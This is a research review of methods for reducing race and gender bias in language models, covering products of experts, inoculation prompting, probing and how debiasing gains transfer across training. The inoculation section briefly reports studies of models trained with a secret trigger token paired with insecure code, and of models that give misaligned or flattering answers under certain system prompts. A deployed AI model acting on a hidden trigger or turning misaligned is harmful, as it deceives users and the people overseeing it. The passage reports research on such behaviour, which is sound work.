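Products of this form are common in current practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to earn high scores from a model of human preferences. Go and colleagues explain that the target of this training is a(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where a(x) is the original model's probability of producing text x, r(x) is the text's score, and β controls how far the trained model may move from the original. But each score is based on a single text, and a single biography does not show whether half of all biographies are about women.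 Rewarding every text about a woman as strongly as possible would make the model write almost exclusively about women.

### Equal shares and equal treatment

The mathematics works for any target, so the developer has to choose one. Khalifa and colleagues chose 50% for women and describe their targets for the four fields as arbitrary. They also cite women's share of biographies in English Wikipedia as 18.58%. Matching that share would need a factor of 2.9 instead of 12.5. The right target depends on the use. Half seems reasonable for invented characters in a textbook, but the model also writes about politicians born in the 1730s, and making half of them women would be historically inaccurate.

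A balanced share can also leave every stereotype in place. Suppose a model writes only about nurses and doctors, and 10% of its biographies are about women. Raising women to 50% makes each of their biographies nine times as likely relative to the men's:

| Per 1,000 biographies | Female nurses | Female doctors | Male nurses | Male doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 20 | 180 | 720 |
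| Target with 50% women | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

Half the people are now women and half are nurses, so both totals look fair, but 80% of the women are still nurses and 80% of the men are still doctors. A separate target for nurses would not change this, because it would favour male and female nurses equally.

To break the link, developers need a target for the combination, such as the share of texts about female nurses. The tests on single fields do this for one field at a time, but the resulting model writes about little else. Covering many occupations, and race as well as gender, would require many targets, and many of the combinations would be rare in the original model's output. The factor also does not change how the biographies are worded, so if the original model describes women by their looks and men by their achievements, the adjusted model will too.

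### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting may avoid the need to find a view of the text that contains only the bias. Developers describe the unwanted trait, add the description to every training prompt, and leave it out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the idea independently and published it in the same month, in two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

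In the simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered other questions in English but still often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but learned almost no capitalisation.

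The prompt works much like a bias-only model. The prompted model's probability for a word is its unprompted probability multiplied by a factor that represents the prompt's effect. Suppose 90% of the women in the fine-tuning text are nurses and the rest are surgeons. Without a prompt, the model gives "nurse" a probability of 50%, but with the instruction "Assume that women are nurses" it gives 90%. The prompted prediction already matches the text, so the average gradient on the nurse logit is zero, as it is with a bias-only model.

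Wichers and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula:

change in the trait without the prompt = k · (level in the training data − level with the prompt before training)

The number k measures how much of the change from training with the prompt carries over to use without it. If 80% of the training answers flatter the user, and the prompt makes the untrained model flatter 60% of the time, training has to add only 20 points. If k is 1, a model that flattered 10% of the time without the prompt ends at 30%, whereas ordinary training would take it to 80%. Training with a prompt that elicits more flattery than the data contains reduces flattery below its starting level, just as an overconfident bias-only model over-corrects. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most of 32 comparisons.

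The prompt can also keep the model from learning something useful. Wichers and colleagues trained the model on playful, brief answers with a prompt that asked for brevity. It learned almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When they trained it on empathetic, playful answers with a prompt that asked for playfulness, it learned neither trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

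### Experiments with inoculation prompts

None of the main experiments in either paper concerned race or gender. A test by Wichers and colleagues on restaurant reviews is the closest to the original work on bias-only models. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and the others always had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. An instruction that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment recovered most of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B had lost to this shortcut. Instructions about food or shoe size did much worse, so the effect depends on naming the right pattern.

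A second test trained Qwen-2-7B on Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five training prompts, including one asking for "a very mean and disrespectful response", reduced harassment in the model's later replies more than asking it to be respectful at use. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, failed. This test measures the replies' overall toxicity, which can fall while the gap between groups hardly changes, as the toxicity experiments with *DExperts* showed.

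Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly elicits the trait before training. In the four settings where they could measure it, the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the trait and how much it later helped ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

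Tan and colleagues' result on hidden triggers may be the most relevant to social bias. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that paired a secret token in the prompt with insecure code. Such training normally makes the model behave badly in unrelated conversations whenever the token appears. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" without specifying which one largely prevented this. A description of a stereotype might likewise cover proxies that nobody has listed, but this is untested.

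### Where the likeness ends

A bias-only model can remove an association learned in pretraining, but a well-matched inoculation prompt does not. Suppose a model initially gives "nurse" a 70% probability when the pronoun is "she", and the prompt raises this to 90%, matching the training text. The average gradient is then zero, so the model stays at 70% without the prompt. Inoculation prompting therefore mainly prevents fine-tuning from adding to the bias, which is a serious limit because so much social bias comes from pretraining.

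The prompt's effect can also change during training, because it depends on the parameters being trained. Wichers and colleagues saw early signs in two of their settings that the protection weakens with longer training.

Finally, developers can't delete an inoculated model's response to a prompt the way they can delete a bias-only model. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could still bring out the unwanted behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) confirms this for GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model gave misaligned answers under various system prompts, including a harmless one. A generator inoculated against gender stereotypes could therefore look unbiased in a standard test but produce them when a company's system prompt asks for, say, stories set in a 1950s office. A test for racial or gender bias would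 have to vary the system prompt as well as the demographic group.

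## What information about race and gender remains inside the model

A classifier can make fair decisions and still record each person's gender in its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from a text. Researchers look for such information by freezing the model and training a small second classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as gender from the representations alone.

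Probes detect gender very easily. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, probed pretrained models from BERT to Llama and OpenAI's embedding models. On the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, the simplest kind of probe scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for gender, where 1 is perfect. Dialect was harder to detect. Many of the probes for African American English failed to train, and those for OpenAI's models did no better than guessing.

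### Measuring how easily a probe succeeds

A probe's accuracy can be misleading, because a large probe can memorise its training examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) trained one probe to read parts of speech from a language model's representations and another to read tags assigned to words at random. At one layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the parts of speech and 91.9% for the random tags, even though the model could not have learned the random tags.

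Their alternative also counts the effort a probe needs. Suppose Alice has a set of representations with their gender labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible:

1. Alice sends a first block of labels at one bit each.
2. Alice and Bob both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
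4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The total is the description length. Compression is the number of bits needed without a probe, divided by this total. The description length was 96,000 bits for the real tags above and 515,000 for the random ones, a much clearer difference than the accuracies gave.

Suppose Alice has 1,000 gender labels, half of them female, and sends them in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. If the probe assigns the correct labels a probability of 80% after the first block and 95% after the second, the total is 100 + 97 + 44 = 241 bits, for a compression of 4.1. If it assigns them only 60% after the first block but the same 95% after the second, the total is 366 bits and the compression is 2.7. Both probes end up equally good, but compression is higher for the first set of representations because the probe needs fewer labels to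 predict gender well from them.

### Debiased models that reveal more of the shortcut

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used this measure on models trained to ignore dataset shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT on the sentence-pair collections SNLI and MNLI and on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They used probes to detect three properties, none of which concerns a social group: whether the second sentence (in FEVER, the claim) contained a negative word, whether all its words occurred in the first sentence, and whether it was a subsequence of the first.

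The study compared products of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation. Confidence regularisation trains a model to imitate an ordinary model's predictions, which are first made less confident where a bias-only model is confident. Some bias-only models received the shortcut features directly. Others, either TinyBERT or a BERT trained on a small sample of the data, had to learn the shortcut from the data. The table shows results for the subsequence shortcut on MNLI, with accuracy on the HANS pairs where that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

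| BERT, average of five runs | Compression | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, given the shortcut features | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT, trained jointly | 4.3 | 27.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT, trained jointly | 4.7 | 57.6% |

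Every method made the model's decisions depend less on the shortcut but made the shortcut easier to read from the representations. Strengthening one method had the same effect. When Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ, which controls the strength of debiased focal loss, from 1 to 4, compression increased, meaning that the shortcut became easier to read. Nine other linguistic properties, such as tense, became hardly any easier to read, so debiasing did not simply make the representations more informative about everything.

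The pattern is less regular elsewhere. The correlation between improved decisions and compression was positive in six of the seven combinations of shortcut and dataset (0.29 to 0.76) and negative in the other (−0.26). Each correlation rests on only six to eight methods, too few for any to be statistically significant alone. On FEVER, a product of experts with a claim-only model left compression almost unchanged (2.97 to 3.00). On SNLI, two methods improved the decisions while lowering compression for word overlap. The safer conclusion is that these methods don't remove the shortcut from the representations and often make it more prominent.

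### Why a debiased model may need the feature

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe shortcut features such as the word "not" as necessary because changing them tends to change the right answer, although they don't determine it alone. Changing an irrelevant feature, such as the director's name in a film review, would not affect the answer. To stop treating "not" as proof of a contradiction, a model must learn how the word combines with others, and anyone who can recover "not good" from the model's representation can also recover "not".

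Joshi and colleagues tested both kinds of feature, necessary and irrelevant, with RoBERTa-large. The necessary feature was word overlap between two sentences. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some MNLI sentence pairs, 90% of which were labelled neutral.

| Compression | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced training data | 3.6 | 10.2 |
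| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

In occupation prediction, gender should resemble the exclamation marks. If so, the probe results are discouraging for products of experts. Balancing the data made the marks much harder to detect, but using a product of experts made little difference, and the probe still detected them 99.9% of the time.

A model may also need to represent an irrelevant feature to offset its effect. Suppose BERT already links "she" to "nurse" before fine-tuning. Training against a gender-only model can weaken that link, or it can leave the link intact and add an equal and opposite correction whenever a text is about a woman. Both solutions give the same decisions and the same loss, but the second requires the model to represent gender.

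There is evidence of such offsetting in image classifiers. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of faces, with a penalty for predicting the attribute more often in one group than in another. In 71 of 72 combinations of attribute and group, a stronger penalty went with a more accurate probe for the group. On some tasks, they could closely reproduce the fair network's decisions with a simple sum:

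fair score ≈ ordinary score + a · (predicted group) + constant

In effect, the network guessed each person's group and adjusted its decision threshold accordingly. Its training penalty enforces independence, meaning that predictions must be unrelated to group, and this requires such an adjustment whenever the true rates differ between groups. A product of experts that accounts for gender and class proportions is instead designed for separation, meaning that predictions should be unrelated to group among people with the same true label, so it may push the model less strongly to represent gender.

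### Methods that leave less behind

*BLIND* found the opposite trend for social attributes. Orgad and Belinkov probed BERT for gender in the biographies and for dialect, their proxy for race, in the tweets. Compression tended to fall in both tasks as they raised γ, although some settings were noisy. This happened whether the detector predicted the person's group or only the main model's success.

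*BLIND* suggests that the results differ because Mendelson and Belinkov modelled the biased features explicitly, whereas its own detectors used group membership or success as a stand-in. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of Mendelson and Belinkov's largest increases came from TinyBERT, which was given no information about the shortcut. The distinction between necessary and irrelevant features fits better, because classifying contradictions requires information about negation, while classifying occupations does not require information about gender. But it doesn't explain why debiased focal loss failed to make the exclamation marks harder to detect inside the model. The detectors may matter too, because the group detector in *BLIND* steers training away from texts that reveal the person's group.

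*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes another approach, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), which changes the representations directly. For each training example, DCT finds others with the same label but the least similar bias, and pulls their representations together. It also finds an example with a different label but a very similar bias, and pushes the two apart. Applied to biographies, it would move a female surgeon closer to male surgeons and away from female nurses. This contrastive loss makes up a tenth of the total loss, and the ordinary loss makes up the rest.

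DCT lowered compression for all three shortcuts that Mendelson and Belinkov had studied. For word overlap on MNLI, compression was 3.29 with ordinary training, 3.68 with a product of experts and 2.79 with DCT. DCT also raised accuracy on HANS from 61.2% to 68.3%, slightly above the 67.3% for the product of experts. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 84.2% with DCT but fell by 2.5 points with the product of experts. So a model can rely less on a shortcut without making it easier to detect in its representations. Still, DCT was far from removing the information, since the probe detected overlap 85% of the time, down from 89%. Lyu and colleagues did not test gender or race.

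### Do internal measures track biased decisions?

Orgad and colleagues also probed their RoBERTa occupation classifiers for gender. The table shows compression and the correlation across occupations between the true-positive-rate gap and the share of women, before and after they retrained only the final layer on the original, unbalanced data.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Correlation | Correlation after retraining |
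|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by discarding examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Before retraining, compression predicted the decisions poorly. Deleting gendered words left the least gender information but a strong correlation. Discarding examples more than halved the correlation, even though most of the gender information remained. Across all runs, compression explained about 5% of the variation in the correlation before retraining and 30% afterwards.

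Orgad and colleagues conclude that high compression reveals superficial debiasing, which retraining can undo. The table only partly supports this, since the last two models ended up with almost the same correlation despite very different compression. Not all the bias returned, either. On their measure of sufficiency, where 0 is unbiased, the model trained on fewer examples rose only from 1.22 to 1.32 after retraining, while the original model scored 9.70 after the same retraining.

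A further test shows that the stored information can matter little. Pretrained RoBERTa, with a gender compression of 10.12, was left unchanged, and only a final layer was trained on the balanced data. The correlation was 0.15, lower than for any model in the table, even though RoBERTa's representations held more gender information than those of any of these models.

Compression was a much better indicator of bias in coreference resolution, where a system decides whether "she" refers to, say, the physician or the secretary. It explained 82% of the variation in the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and 71% after retraining. The difference is probably due to what the probes predicted. The biography probe predicted an actual person's gender, while the coreference probe predicted the gender stereotypically associated with a job, with the pronouns hidden. The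 information the coreference probe looked for, such as an association between secretaries and women, is itself the bias.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured gender information in each layer of several encoders. It declined over most of the layers, often below the level in a network with random weights, then rose to its highest point in the last layer. They also tested four debiasing methods, none of them a product of experts. Only retraining BERT-large from scratch on text with its gendered words replaced reliably reduced gender information. It lowered compression, their measure of that information, from 23.1 to 12.0 in the last layer.

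In other results, compression and the score on the stereotype test CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is unbiased, moved in opposite directions. Extra dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, slightly lowered BERT-base's CrowS-Pairs score, from 58.0 to 57.3, but raised compression from 23.5 to 24.6. Applying the word replacement to an already trained BERT-large lowered compression to 20.3 but raised the CrowS-Pairs score from 55.3 to 56.9.

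Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a model as biased if gender is significantly easier to read from it than from a random network. By that definition, ordinary fine-tuning on occupations often removes the bias, because it reduces gender information below the random network's level. The same happened in Orgad and colleagues' experiment, where compression, which measures how easily gender can be read, was 5.61 for a random RoBERTa and 4.12 for the fine-tuned one. Yet the fine-tuned classifier's errors still followed gender stereotypes, which a probe can miss because it tests whether information is available, not whether the classifier uses it.

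### Remove the information or change the behaviour?

Those who want the information removed argue that encoders are often reused. Companies often take one fine-tuned encoder and attach a new final layer for another task. If the encoder still represents gender clearly and the new training data is skewed, the new layer can learn the stereotype again, as happened when Orgad and colleagues retrained their final layer. A team told that the encoder was "debiased" might not check for this.

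A 1991 amendment to American civil rights law bans different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests, even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network that infers gender and shifts its threshold accordingly may break this rule, even if nobody gives it a gender label. European law is less strict.

The opposing view is that a model should be judged by its decisions, because it may need to recognise a group to treat its members fairly. When Joshi and colleagues erased word overlap from RoBERTa's representations, accuracy fell sharply on sentence pairs where overlap was misleading, whereas erasing exclamation marks did little harm. A toxicity filter plausibly needs to recognise dialect, since the same word can be an insult in one dialect and friendly in another. Schröder and colleagues likewise note that sensitivity to marginalised groups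 may make a model fairer.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) provides the most direct evidence for this view on race. It compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that makes a model follow human values. In ambiguous contexts, the aligned model was 52% less likely to interpret "black" and "white" as race rather than colour, and it made more stereotyped associations in response to indirect prompts. The paper argues for strengthening the model's awareness of race so that it can recognise and suppress such associations.

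If nobody will retrain a classifier, its decisions are a better test of bias than compression, which predicted them poorly on the biographies. The information remaining in an encoder is a risk if others will build on it, but a probe measures that risk only indirectly. Developers can measure it directly by training a new final layer on typical, unbalanced data and checking the gaps between groups again. None of these studies ran this test on a model trained in a product of experts, or probed such a model for gender or race.

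## How far the measured gains hold

A debiasing method that lowers one bias score can leave another unchanged or raise it. In an early large comparison, *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) applied five methods to BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 and tested the resulting models for gender, racial and religious bias.

### Five methods and three kinds of bias

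Two of the five methods train the model further on Wikipedia. Counterfactual data augmentation swaps words such as "he" and "she" in that text, and the other method uses extra dropout. SentenceDebias and INLP remove directions linked to a group from the model's representations. Only the fifth method, self-debiasing, resembles a product of experts, and none of the five trains against a bias-only model.

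The table shows the small GPT-2's stereotype scores on StereoSet, where a score of 50 counts as unbiased. The perplexity is for the version debiased for gender.

| GPT-2 | Gender | Race | Religion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 62.7 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 30.2 |
| Counterfactual data | 64.0 | 57.3 | 63.6 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 63.4 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 37.4 |
| INLP | 60.2 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 42.5 |
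| SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 65.5 |
| Self-debiasing | 60.8 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 31.9 |

Self-debiasing was the most reliable method. It lowered the score for all three kinds of bias on both GPT-2 and BERT, and it raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 6%. The other methods were less consistent on biases other than gender. On BERT, four of the five methods lowered the gender score, but only two lowered the race score.

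SentenceDebias brought GPT-2's scores closest to 50 but more than doubled its perplexity, so some of the gain may come from worse predictions. A rough calculation suggests that this is not the whole explanation. GPT-2 preferred a meaningful word to a nonsensical one on 91.0% of the items before debiasing and 87.4% afterwards. Replacing about 9% of its choices with random choices between the two words would produce that drop, but would lower the gender score only to about 61.5. However, the damage could affect choices between two meaningful words more than choices between a meaningful word and a nonsensical one.

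The results varied even more on CrowS-Pairs, a similar test that uses paired sentences. SentenceDebias moved GPT-2's religion score from 62.9 to 35.2, leaving it slightly further from 50 than before, on the other side. The test has only 105 pairs about religion, so each pair changes the score by almost a point.

Debiasing hardly affected the models' performance on ordinary language tasks. After fine-tuning, BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of such tasks, was 77.7 without debiasing and between 76.3 and 77.8 with it. Meade and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning lets a model relearn useful information that debiasing removed. Fine-tuning could also restore the bias in this way.

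### Debiasing before fine-tuning

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) debiased BERT-large in three ways. They trained one version on counterfactual data, applied SentenceDebias to another, and trained the third with Context-debias, which aims to make the model's representations of words such as "nurse" unrelated to those of words such as "she". They then fine-tuned each version to predict occupations from the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, using only the seven most female and seven most male occupations.

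Two scores measure bias before fine-tuning, and lower is better for both. SEAT compares how close stereotyped words are to female and male words in the model's representations. The pronoun score compares the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "_ is a doctor". The last three columns show the true-positive-rate gap after fine-tuning on the original biographies, on a copy without gendered words and names, and on a copy that adds gender-swapped versions.

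| BERT-large | SEAT | Pronoun score | Gap, original data | Gap, words deleted | Gap, words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1.68 | 1.30 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.122 |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 1.65 | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| SentenceDebias | 1.68 | 0.51 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.121 |
| Counterfactual data | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.116 |

Debiasing the pretrained model barely changed the gap. Changing the fine-tuning data helped somewhat more. Each difference is within the reported spread of 0.02 to 0.03, but swapping narrowed the gap for all four versions of BERT and all four of ALBERT.

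The effect was larger in toxicity detection, where swapping lowered the gap in false positives between comments about women and men from 0.118 to 0.065. Counterfactual pretraining alone left the gap at 0.114, but combining it with swapping lowered the gap to 0.038.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, obtained a similar result with RoBERTa and biographies without pronouns. Before fine-tuning, they applied SentenceDebias at strengths up to 50 times the standard setting. At every strength, the classifier recognised male surgeons at about 1.3 times the rate it recognised female surgeons.

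They also estimated how much each stage contributed to the final bias. A 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of the female to the male true-positive rate. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as SentenceDebias did for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio.

### Changing the fine-tuning data

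Simple changes to the fine-tuning data can fail to reduce bias. When Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the occupations' biases before and after this rebalancing had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation alone does not prove that rebalancing failed, because it would be 1 even if every bias had halved. But Steed and colleagues also describe the biases as stable, and Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, report the same for BERT.

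This conflicts with the experiment by Orgad and colleagues, in which discarding examples more than halved the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women. The results may differ because Steed's and Baksi's teams had removed the pronouns from the text. More of the remaining bias may then come from words such as "mother", which neither balanced data nor a product of experts fully neutralises.

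Deleting group words from the fine-tuning data can also fail, because a pretrained model has already learned associations with them. Baksi and colleagues found that their classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. They suggest that BERT can learn this association from hostile uses in its pretraining text, even if the word never appears during fine-tuning.

*Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022) masked both group words and their likely proxies while fine-tuning BERT. The likely proxies were words that occurred with a group word more often than chance would predict. The toxicity test used template sentences with 50 identity terms.

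| BERT | Toxicity, false-positive rate | Occupation gap | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.3% | 0.145 | 86.0% |
| Group words masked | 7.7% | 0.103 | 85.9% |
| Group words and proxies masked | 1.8% | 0.088 | 84.4% |
| 30% of words masked at random | 7.7% | 0.110 | 85.4% |

Masking proxies clearly helped in toxicity detection. On real comments, the average false-positive rate also fell, from 3.6% to 1.7%. The occupation result is less impressive, because random masking achieved about 60% of the improvement. The paper also describes the biographies as already lacking names and pronouns, but masking pronouns produced a large gain, so the ordinary classifier probably saw the pronouns.

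Baksi and colleagues likewise report smaller biases in every occupation after deleting the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's representations. Their results appear mostly in charts. They claim in their abstract that even slight changes in how often words occur together significantly affect a pretrained model, but this contradicts their experiments, in which their own rebalancing had no significant effect.

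One study scored each word in a biography by its position along a gender direction in a set of word vectors. The biography's average score identified the person's gender with 96% accuracy. Where developers have no recorded gender labels, the bias-only model in a product of experts could use this average as its input.

### Where in training to apply the product

For a classifier, these results support applying the product during the final fine-tuning, on the data for the actual task, where the bias-only model can learn how gender predicts the labels that the main model is about to learn. If the product were applied earlier, it would cancel a different association, and the classifier could then relearn the stereotype during ordinary fine-tuning. Developers should apply the product again, with correct labels, whenever they retrain the classifier.

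Some evidence suggests that debiasing can carry over to later fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes an approach in which developers first fine-tune a model on one or more tasks with an objective that reduces bias, then replace the final layer and fine-tune the model on another task without that objective. The paper reports that this is a viable way to reduce bias, in tests that included hate speech and occupation prediction. Debiasing through a labelled task may therefore last longer than editing a model's representations directly.

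Many developers now adapt a model by writing a prompt, without further training. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied this with models from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families. Each test sentence mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to decide which person the pronoun referred to. They measured how much more often the model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

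Researchers compared the choices implied by the model's word probabilities with its answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of biases was at least 0.94, but the size of the bias changed. For Llama 3 70B, the average difference fell from 22.0 points to 9.9, and to 2.7 on sentences with only one correct answer. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher when the model was given worked examples, including anti-stereotypical ones, and none of the debiasing prompts worked consistently.

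The high correlation is expected, since one model with unchanged parameters produced both sets of answers. The comparison across training stages is more informative. For Mistral and Falcon, the biases before and after instruction tuning correlated above 0.98. A company that only prompts a model has no later training stage in which to apply a product of experts, so the model's developer would have to reduce the bias earlier, or the company would have to correct the output.

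### Why the measures disagree

Some measures test different parts of a model. In the experiments by Tokpo and colleagues, Context-debias did very well on SEAT because its training separates job words from gender words inside the model, which is close to what SEAT measures. SentenceDebias changes only the model's output representations. In a sentence such as "_ is a doctor", this mainly affects the missing pronoun, so the pronoun score improves while the association with "doctor" remains inside the model.

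Bias tests can measure different kinds of unfairness. After SentenceDebias, swapping the gendered words in a biography changed the classifier's probabilities by 0.007 on average, down from 0.051, but the gap in true-positive rates between men and women barely changed. The classifier had almost stopped responding to gendered words, but men's and women's biographies differ in many other ways that can act as proxies for gender, and a test that only swaps words will miss them.

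The same debiasing method can reduce a model's bias on one measure and increase it on another. After Meade and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text with racial terms swapped, it showed less racial bias on SEAT (0.45 to 0.14) and StereoSet (58.9 to 57.3) but more on CrowS-Pairs (59.7 to 60.7). Tong and colleagues' expert pair similarly improved Llama's stereotype score for race but widened the gap between its next-word probabilities for different groups.

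Bias scores also depend on the choice of words in the test sentences. In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words in StereoSet with synonyms. Without any debiasing, GPT-2 Medium's gender score was 65.6 on the original words and 52.5 on the synonyms. Either the synonyms were poor substitutes or much of the measured bias was tied to particular words. Both are reasons not to rely on one list of sentences, especially one that resembles the debiasing data.

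Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that mismatched measures explain some of the conflicting findings on whether bias survives fine-tuning. Earlier studies often used one measure for the pretrained model and an unrelated one for the finished system. If their results differ, researchers cannot tell whether the bias disappeared or the second measure failed to detect it.

### Counterfactual data and model editing

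BiasEdit, introduced by Xu and colleagues, uses a small editor network to change a small part of a model's parameters. The editor receives a signal showing how the model treats a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, then changes some of the model's last layers to make the two sentences equally likely. A second term in the editor's loss keeps the probability of a nonsensical version of the sentence unchanged. As with training against a bias-only model, nothing extra has to run afterwards.

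The table compares BiasEdit with older methods on StereoSet. The number in brackets is the change in the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful word to a nonsensical one.

| Stereotype score | GPT-2 Medium, gender | GPT-2 Medium, race | Llama 3 8B, gender | Llama 3 8B, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 65.6 | 61.6 | 72.3 | 65.0 |
| Counterfactual data | 63.3 (−0.2) | 61.4 (−3.0) | not tested | not tested |
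| INLP | 63.2 (−5.2) | 60.0 (−1.5) | 68.2 (−1.4) | 65.2 (−0.1) |
| SentenceDebias | 68.0 (+0.3) | 59.0 (+1.5) | 68.6 (−0.2) | 65.0 (−1.1) |
| Self-debiasing | 60.3 (−3.5) | 57.3 (−4.1) | 65.5 (−40.0) | 60.9 (−2.5) |
| BiasEdit | 49.4 (−8.8) | 56.3 (−5.1) | 49.2 (−13.4) | 53.5 (−11.8) |

BiasEdit came closest to 50 in every column, but it often considerably weakened the model's other abilities. Llama's preference for meaningful words fell by about 12 to 13 points, although Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language modelling as small. Llama's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, while two other tests showed little change. With self-debiasing, Llama did far worse on the gender items, choosing the meaningful word only slightly more often than chance.

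The evaluation also heavily favours BiasEdit. At test time, the editor apparently received each batch of test sentences, adjusted the model to treat them equally, and was scored on the same batch. The older methods had no access to the test sentences before scoring. The researchers did train the editor on a separate part of StereoSet, with different stereotyped words. Xu and colleagues also report the best result among several choices of layers, which raises the same concern as Clark and colleagues' use of test results to choose the learned-mixin penalties.

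In the synonym test, BiasEdit left GPT-2 Medium's gender score at 52.5. It lowered that model's race score from 53.7 to 48.5, but it moved Mistral 7B's gender score from 48.2 to 58.2. The method may therefore be correcting particular sentences more than general stereotypes.

Tong and colleagues also corrected GPT-2 Medium and started from nearly the same scores, so their product of experts can be compared indirectly. Their expert pair reached 63.1 for gender and 50.1 for race, while the preference for meaningful words fell by only 1.2 and 1.6 points. The pair did about as well as counterfactual data on gender and much better on race. It also did better than BiasEdit on race, even though its training sentences came from a different source than the test.

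### A method that worked less well at a larger scale

The main experiments on race and gender with classifiers trained in a product of experts, or with the related focal loss, used models such as BERT and RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) tested self-debiasing, which is related to the methods that correct output, on GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and on the much larger BlenderBot 3, a conversational model with 175 billion.

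On GPT-2 XL, self-debiasing reduced toxic or disrespectful text by an average of 46% across six sets of prompts. On BlenderBot 3, a larger model, it made such text more common on three sets and less common on the other three. Ordinary instructions in the prompt worked better for BlenderBot 3, reducing such text by an average of 28%. Esiobu and colleagues suggest that large models respond better to instructions but are harder to steer by changing the probabilities of individual words.

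They also counted the groups for which they could not rule out an above-average rate of toxic or disrespectful text. On the largest set of prompts, self-debiasing lowered the share of these groups from 66.8% to 64.0% for GPT-2 XL but raised it from 79.2% to 94.8% for BlenderBot 3.

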